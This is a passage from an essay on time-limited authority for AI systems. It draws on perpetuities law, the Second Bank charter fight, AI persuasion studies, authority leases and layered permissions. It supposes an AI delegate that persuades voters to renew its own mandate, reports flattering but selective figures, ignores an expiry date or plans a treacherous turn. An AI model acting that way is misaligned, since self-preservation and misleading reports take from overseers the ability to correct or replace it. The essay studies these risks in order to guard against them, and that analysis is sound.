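Perpetuities law would probably not free a council from a similar contract. If the clause reads "Ten years, with nine further terms at the supplier's option", the supplier can renew without any vote by the council. The supplier could defend the clause with an argument that the House of Lords accepted in 1715. A tenant had taken a ruined mill on a 21-year lease that could be renewed for ever, and the Lords enforced the promise of renewal because he and his partners had relied on it when they spent money rebuilding the mill. The council can avoid that dispute by repaying the supplier's investment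 under a separate contract and stating that only the council's vote can continue the system's authority.

### A bank's campaign for its own charter

In 1816 Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter. The Bank held the government's deposits, and its lending affected businesses across the country. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for a new charter in January 1832, four years early, because his allies thought President Andrew Jackson wouldn't dare refuse in an election year.

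The Bank paid to print and distribute friendly speeches and articles, and it had lent money to congressmen and newspaper editors. The new charter passed the Senate by 28 votes to 20 and the House by 107 to 85. Jackson vetoed it, the Senate failed to override the veto, and he won the election. The old charter lapsed in 1836.

If the charter had been permanent, the Bank would have survived under the same president and Congress, because Jackson would have needed Congress to repeal it and both houses had just voted for the Bank. But the charter had an end date, so the Bank's supporters needed either the president's signature or two thirds of each house to renew it.

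In 1833 Jackson began to move the government's money elsewhere. Biddle cut the Bank's lending sharply, partly to protect the Bank and partly, as his letters show, because he thought only visible suffering would change minds in Congress. Businesses failed and petitions reached Washington, but the pressure turned many people against the Bank. Biddle then obtained a state charter from Pennsylvania, so the institution continued after its federal charter ended.

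Biddle's defeat shows that a delegate's campaign for renewal can fail, but he lost to a popular president with his own party and newspapers. Few people will organise against a system that schedules pumps. The council can at least stop the delegate from choosing the date of the vote, and it should investigate any unexplained drop in service before the vote.

### Persuasion by the delegate

The Bank sent the same pamphlets to everyone, but an AI system that already answers residents' questions about their bills could argue with each resident individually. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how good current models are at this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

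In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI system. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, and the best could win £1,000.

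| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching made no statistically significant difference to their results.

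The fourth experiment used real money. Each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects could change a close vote. Suppose 9,000 residents plan to vote for renewing the water mandate and 11,000 plan to vote against it. In the week before the vote, the system talks to 2,500 of the opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for different groups of human persuaders. If people vote as they say they will, 1,200 of the 2,500 change sides, and renewal wins by 10,200 to 9,800. If human canvassers talked to the same 2,500 people instead, 600 to 850 would change sides, and renewal would fail.

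That example overstates the AI's likely influence. The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than most people would want to spend discussing a water system's pumps. The models were also instructed to persuade, so the experiments show how persuasive they can be but not whether an AI running a water system would try to persuade voters.

The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation in winter would therefore have little effect on a vote the following autumn. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up for councillors who use the system every week.

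### Information and skills

An AI system may win renewal without campaigning if it supplies most of the facts that councillors see. For example, it might accurately report that it maintained water pressure 99.8% of the time, when all the failures fell on one poor district. Councillors who rely on that summary will vote to renew without knowing this.

Voters also cannot easily tell when a claim is false. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how much listeners thought the speaker had made things up (*r* = 0.05). The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. A long, confident report could therefore win votes even if much of it was wrong.

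Councillors also have to compare the system with the alternatives. After ten years they know its faults, but they can only guess how well another supplier or a human crew would do. The records don't help much, because they include no year in which anyone else ran the network.

Suppose that when the AI system starts running the pumps, the city employs ten people who can run them by hand and needs six to cover every shift. Each year it loses 15% of those who remain and trains no replacements. After three years, about six are left (10 × 0.85³). After four, there are about five, too few to cover every shift, so the council can no longer safely vote no. Only two are left after ten years, and a unanimous vote to renew then would not show that anyone was satisfied with the system.

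The operators who stay may also lose their skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the use of AI may explain part of the fall. Still, those doctors kept doing colonoscopies, whereas the city's operators might not operate a pump for years.

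### Keeping the vote free

The most important remedy is a working alternative. A crew of six trained operators at $90,000 each would cost $540,000 a year, nearly half of the $1.2 million the supplier would earn at $100,000 a month, so much of the saving from automation might disappear. Several neighbouring cities could share a crew, although a regional drought might then leave them all short. The council could refuse to hold a renewal vote unless the crew had run the whole network for a week in the past year. If the crew couldn't do it, the council would find out while there was still time to hire people.

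If the council votes no, the city should also be able to keep whatever else it buys from the supplier. Zhang and Xu argue that users should be able to end an AI agent's authority without closing the account it works in. The council could likewise keep the supplier's software for displaying leaks and pressure and take away the system's right to give orders. More councillors would then feel able to vote no.

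An outside engineer could provide independent evidence by reading some of the pressure gauges directly and choosing which shortage decisions to examine. The council should pay the engineer from its own budget, and councillors should receive the engineer's short report before the supplier's long one. These steps won't help if councillors then ask the water system to summarise both reports.

Requiring a supermajority makes it harder to win renewal through persuasion. In the earlier example, renewal won 51% of the vote, so it would fail under a 60% requirement. Illinois requires 60% to keep a judge, and in 2020 Justice Thomas Kilbride lost his seat on the state's supreme court with about 56% in favour. But the water system would need to persuade only 3,000 people to get from 9,000 votes to 12,000. At a 48% success rate, that would take 6,250 conversations, or about 1,460 hours, which is easy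 for software that can hold hundreds of conversations at once. A supermajority requirement also lets a minority end a mandate that most people want, so the council should adopt one only if it has operators ready.

A ban on campaigning would limit what the system can say in its conversations. For three months before a vote, the system could answer questions about bills and leaks but refer any question about its renewal to the city clerk. The council can impose this rule on the system, which is its own delegate. The supplier is harder to restrain, because companies in the United States have a constitutional right to political speech. The contract can at least forbid the supplier to use the city's system or customer records in a campaign.

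Councillors will want the system to explain its record, so some communication about renewal is unavoidable. A length limit would help. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, about 50 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It still changed people's minds about as well as an elite debater, but it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without the limits, which gives a fact-checker a better chance of keeping up.

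### Authority leases

The Cyber Daily opinion piece *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions* proposes a small-scale version of renewal for companies. Each AI agent would get an "authority lease" that ends unless a named human owner renews it. The lease would state the owner, the agent's purpose, what the agent may access and do, when the lease ends, and what evidence a renewal requires.

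In a trial, a company would give three agents 30-day leases. Five days before each renewal, each agent's owner would say whether the purpose is still valid, whether the agent still needs every permission, which exceptions or human interventions occurred, and what harm a mistake could do tomorrow. The company would then count the permissions that owners removed.

That count is the best part of the proposal because it helps distinguish owners who are satisfied from those who renew out of habit. If owners renew two hundred leases and remove nothing, they are probably approving them without much thought. This could happen quickly, since a manager with twenty agents on 30-day leases would face about 243 renewals a year and, at four questions each, more than 970 answers. That many could well produce the blanket approvals that Surapani and colleagues warn about. They also note that a permission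 can expire in the middle of a task, so that someone has to approve it again without working out what it was for.

An annual lease would probably be enough for an agent that processes invoices. The water system needs more than an owner's signature, because its obvious owner, the head of the water department, would have to find a new crew if the lease ended. Much of the suggested evidence, such as task completion and exception rates, would also come from records that the agent helps to produce.

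*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* sets out a stricter lease that limits the agent's goal, the phase of the task, the resources it may touch, the kinds of effect it may have, and the number of controlled actions it may take. It also lists the changes to the agent or its situation that leave the grant in force. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent stays within its powers.

The agent's record may justify letting it use more of its authority, up to the maximum the principal has approved. If the council had approved contracts up to $200,000 but started the system at $50,000, a good record could justify raising the limit to $100,000. Raising it to $300,000 would require a new vote. If the agent can produce the evidence for an increase itself, the approved maximum is the only firm security limit. A lower limit is firm only if raising it depends on something outside the agent's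 control, such as an independent evaluator or a new human signature.

Limiting the number of actions makes a busy system come up for renewal sooner. With a limit of 10,000 orders, a system that places ten a day needs renewal after 1,000 days, and one that places a hundred a day needs it after 100 days. A water system could make its 10,000 orders last longer by combining small purchases into large ones, so the council would need to limit spending as well. The scheme is so far only a formal model, and nobody has measured how often harmless changes would suspend a grant or how often users would have to renew one.

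## Using several measures together

The council may want to include all four measures in the same grant, because each covers something the others don't. The water system's mandate could have an outer limit of ten years, a renewal vote every two years, and two triggers, one for when the system becomes four times as capable and one for when half of the original councillors have left. The council then has to specify in the grant which measure governs when they conflict.

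### First to expire and last to expire

The mandate ends when the first measure runs out under a "whichever comes first" rule, and when the last one runs out under a "whichever comes last" rule.

Permissions for AI agents often end as soon as any one of several conditions is met. In the design by Ramil and colleagues, a delegation ends on its expiry date, or earlier if the owner revokes it.

The American uniform act on perpetuities works the second way. The Maine Legislature's *Statutory rule against perpetuities*, which adopts it, makes a future interest valid if it is certain from the start to vest or fail within 21 years after the death of someone then alive, or if it actually vests or fails within ninety years. If a gift is certain to vest within 21 years after a newborn's death, and that child lives to 100, the gift can vest in year 121 and still be valid.

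Maine doesn't let owners write the same rule into their own trusts. Suppose a trust is to last for 90 years or until 21 years after the last of the named people dies, whichever is later. If the last of them dies in year 30, the clause would give the trust 90 years, but the statute limits it to 51 years (30 + 21).

A limit that can be met in any of several ways is only as strict as the most generous of them. For trusts created since July 2025, the West Virginia Legislature's *Statutory rule against perpetuities* replaces the ninety-year period with 1,000 years, unless the trust sets a shorter one. The older test is still in the statute but now has little effect.

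Some software for shared agents also uses the last-to-expire rule. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent chain of authorisation is valid. This avoids cutting off legitimate work, but a single forgotten grant can keep the agent's access open. If five departments share an agent and each independently has a 20% chance of forgetting to end its grant, the chance that at least one forgets is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

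Zhu and Wang combine the two rules. They list every set of grants that would authorise a piece of work, leaving out any grant a set doesn't need. A set ends when the first of its grants ends, and the authority ends when the last set does. Suppose digging up a road requires either both the water mandate (until 2037) and a road permit (until 2031), or the fire department's grant alone (until 2034). The first set ends in 2031 and the second in 2034, so the digging can continue until 2034, provided it is formally moved to the fire department's grant before the permit runs out.

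### The water system's expiry date

The mandate starts on 1 January 2027. Assume that the supplier always installs the best model available, that two thirds of the remaining original councillors keep their seats at each election, and that new members take office in January 2031 and January 2035. If the council never votes to renew, the measures run out as follows.

| Measure | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 7 months |
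|---|---|---|
| Fourfold capability | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| First renewal vote | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |
| Half the council gone | 1 January 2035 | 1 January 2035 |
| Outer limit | 1 January 2037 | 1 January 2037 |
| **Whichever comes first** | **1 September 2027** | **1 March 2028** |
| **Whichever comes last** | **1 January 2037** | **1 January 2037** |

Under the first rule, a grant that appears to last ten years lasts eight or fourteen months. Under the second, the capability and turnover triggers have no practical effect.

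Under "whichever comes last", the system also keeps its authority for another eight years if the council votes no in 2029. If the council votes yes every time, including in January 2037, the latest renewal runs until 2039, so the ten-year limit no longer ends the system's authority. For authority over a water supply, "whichever comes first" is clearly the better starting point.

Each added trigger raises the chance of a false alarm. If a mandate has four independent triggers and each goes off by mistake in 5% of years, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A council that ended the mandate at every false alarm would probably start removing triggers.

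### Too many reviews

Suppose the council votes yes whenever a measure runs out, and each vote restarts every measure except the outer limit. The capability trigger then always fires before the two-year vote is due. The council votes 14 times before 2037 if the doubling time is four months, and 8 times if it is seven months.

Fourteen votes in ten years is manageable for one system. But a city with twenty AI systems under the same rule would hold 280 votes in that time, an average of more than two per monthly meeting.

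Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when people have to approve things too often. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user before it runs a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. And 62% of users had stopped reviewing some commands altogether, either by using a mode that skips the requests or by clicking "don't ask again" for commands to the operating system.

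Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. And a council vote is more like approving a plan than a command. Users may reject plans partly because of taste, but the gap between 39% and 3% is large enough to suggest that people give more attention to a few big decisions than to many small ones.

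The council can keep reviews rare by setting a minimum gap between them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "cooldown periods" for a similar problem, in which a task is passed back and forth between barely qualified agents. For the mandate, a review could fall due after two years or a fourfold rise in capability, whichever comes first, but never within twelve months of the last review.

| Capability doubles every | Reviews before 2037, no minimum gap | Reviews with a twelve-month gap |
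|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 29 | 9 |
| 4 months | 14 | 9 |
| 7 months | 8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 4 | 4 |

The minimum gap is a "whichever comes last" rule inside a "whichever comes first" rule. It also lets the council plan its calendar without a good forecast of AI progress. But the city may wait up to a year for major improvements. If capability doubles every four months, the best model becomes eight times as capable in that year.

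### Suspending authority instead of ending it

A trigger can suspend some or all of the system's authority, rather than end the mandate, until somebody has looked into the problem. This makes a false alarm much less disruptive.

Tallam lists six ways a control system could respond to an action besides allowing or refusing it: pause the agent, refer the question to a human, narrow the agent's powers, change the action, defer it until some condition is met, or undo it. For the water system, narrowing is usually the best response because the pumps have to keep running. If the operators fail their test with planted errors, the AI could keep to the existing pumping schedule while people take back contracts and shortage decisions.

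*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a stronger option, a "circuit breaker" that cancels the active permissions of an agent and its sub-agents after a sudden drop in the agent's reputation score or a warning of suspicious behaviour. The council would want one for a suspected attack on the control room, but only if operators could take over within minutes.

A mandate can stay suspended for years, and officials may quietly give the powers back one at a time because the city needs them. The grant should therefore turn any suspension into a lapse after, say, ninety days unless the council votes to restore the authority. The outer limit and a failed renewal vote should end the mandate outright, because nothing would ever end it if they only suspended it.

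Perpetuities law has something similar to a suspension. Waggoner explains that when a gift is still unsettled at the end of the uniform act's ninety years, a court rewrites it to fit the limit while staying close to what the owner wanted. That is sensible for a trust whose owner is dead, but the council can still write a new grant itself.

### A long mandate made of short permissions

The grant can also combine measures in layers, with a long mandate on top and short permissions underneath. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a design of this kind called AgentBound. It has two levels:

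- A standing delegation, signed by the owner, names the agent, the most it may do, how often it runs, and a fixed expiry date. The agent can't act on this alone.
- A task delegation allows one cycle of work. The software creates a new one for each cycle, within the limits of the standing delegation, and it expires soon afterwards.

Before each cycle, the software fetches the owner's current rules and ties the new permission to that version. In the city's case, the standing delegation would run until 2037 and produce a new permission every day. If the hospital moved and the council then rewrote its shortage priorities on a Monday, Tuesday's permission would use the new list, and nobody would have to authorise the system again.

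These permissions can't outlast the standing delegation, unlike tokens that software can keep renewing. A ten-year grant alone would leave the system working from the rules of 2027, but the daily refresh prevents that.

The design is still untested. Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark for it but have published no results. They assume that every action passes through the checking software and that nobody has stolen its signing keys. Like version numbers, the design can't detect a change that nobody has written into the rules.

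A daily refresh also doesn't address changes that happen during the day. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) looked at 17 security problems, since fixed, in three agent products. In twelve, the agent did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a final check at the moment an action takes effect, to confirm that the grant is still in force, the facts behind it still hold, and it covers this exact action. He tested five models whose instructions stated the rule. When they received timely notice of a change, three avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and the other two avoided fewer. Without the notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. The city's bank should make the final check on a payment, because the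 agent can't be relied on to do it.

| Layer | What it catches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year outer limit | Decades of renewal out of habit | Anything that goes wrong before 2037 |
| Two-yearly vote | A grant everyone has forgotten | Persuasion, or a city with no other crew |
| Capability trigger | A new model that can get round old limits | Improvements that tests miss or the supplier hides |
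| Turnover trigger | A grant whose makers have gone | A council with safe seats |
| Daily permission | Stolen credentials and old rules | Changes that nobody has put into the rules |
| Check at the moment of action | An approval withdrawn an hour earlier | A bad rule, correctly applied |

None of these layers undoes a decision with lasting effects, so the council still has to reserve those for itself.

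### The four measures compared

This table applies the five tests for a substitute for a lifespan to the measures as they would work for the city.

| Test | Calendar date | Turnover of councillors | Change in capability | Renewal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The holder can't move it | Yes, if someone else keeps the clock | Mostly | No, the supplier can hide improvements | No, the system can persuade voters |
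| Anyone can read it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its length suits the risk | Only if someone chose well | No | Partly, for risks from new models | Partly, since voters can refuse |
| It tracks the people affected | Only by a lucky guess | Partly, through their councillors | No | Yes |
| It runs out without anyone acting | Yes | No, someone has to keep count | No, someone has to run the tests | Yes |

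Together, an end date and a renewal vote pass every test except the one about risk. If the system's authority ends on that date or when it loses a vote, whichever comes first, the date also limits the damage from persuasion, because the authority would end in 2037 even if the system won every vote. The capability trigger is meant to pass the risk test, and even a rough version helps, provided that it only suspends authority.

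The turnover trigger adds the least. Because elections happen every four years and renewal votes every two, each new council decides on the mandate anyway. In the worked example, the trigger would fire in January 2035, when a renewal vote is already due. The trigger is more useful for company boards and private individuals, who have no scheduled vote.

### Lower stakes

Few people would set up six layers for an assistant that answers their email. Maria could give hers a one-year mandate that ends sooner if her executor submits a death certificate. If the mandate lapses while she is on holiday, a few bills may go unpaid, so a reminder a month before it expires is probably enough. Zhang and Xu propose letting users authorise tasks separately and requiring extra confirmation for high-risk actions.

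*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends giving a company's agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, an agent should get access only when it needs it and only until the immediate task ends. An invoice agent could have an annual lease that is suspended if its human sponsor leaves.

The company can also set a stricter standard for more serious actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act alone only if the probability that the action meets all the rules reaches a set minimum, which never falls as the action becomes more severe. The minimum might be 95% for a $200 invoice and 99.9% for one of $200,000. If the probability is lower, the agent has to ask a person. People would then approve the rules and the exceptions, so they would have far fewer requests to click through.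 The method depends on accurate probabilities, because an overconfident agent would ask too seldom.

A public utility needs both kinds of permission. Software can issue the daily permission to run the pumps, since the operators can correct a bad schedule within hours. Cutting off a district is rare and dangerous enough for a human to approve it each time.

### A guardian with no expiry date

The hardest case is a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people in nearly every field, with broad powers to prevent wars, epidemics and attacks by other AI systems. If it has done this well for fifty years, there is a serious argument that its mandate should never expire.

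Handing over such powers may be the most dangerous thing people ever do with them. Every enemy knows the date, the successor has no track record, and for a while either both systems hold the powers or neither does. If each handover carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and one takes place every ten years, the nine handovers in a century carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If the guardian has a yearly risk of 0.05%, leaving it in place for the century carries a risk of about 5%.

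The difficulty of enforcement strengthens the argument, because a guardian this powerful would leave only if it chose to. A bad guardian would ignore the expiry date, so the date would remove only the good ones, which people should want to keep.

Fifty good years are much weaker evidence of a guardian's safety than they seem. Its long-term risk depends on its yearly risk of going wrong, which nobody could know. If that were 1%, the guardian would still have about a 61% chance of fifty clean years, but its risk over a century would be 63%. A system planning a treacherous turn could also have a perfect record. This doesn't prove that replacing the guardian is safer, since nobody would know the successor's risk either.

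The 2% isn't fixed either. People can rehearse a handover, transfer one power at a time, and keep the old system available to help. A society that does this every ten years should get better at it. One that has never done it will still need a handover if the guardian fails, and will have to manage its first one in an emergency. Expiry also doesn't have to mean removal, because people can vote to renew a good guardian. (A superintelligent system could probably win any vote it wanted to win, so renewal alone is a weak safeguard here. A firm outer limit is stronger, but it really would remove a good guardian.)

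The point about enforcement is correct for a system that nobody can overrule, but it is a better argument against creating such a mandate than for making one permanent. It also leaves out what may be the most likely kind of guardian, one that obeys its instructions, including the expiry date, after those instructions have stopped suiting the people who live under them. An end date works on that system and solves the old problem of the dead hand, in which past decisions continue to bind people in the present.

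If people ever grant powers on this scale, they could divide them into five mandates of ten years each, with one expiring every two years. A failed handover would then affect only a fifth of the powers. Each mandate would have to go to a different system, because a system that held all five could use the other four to keep the one that was expiring.
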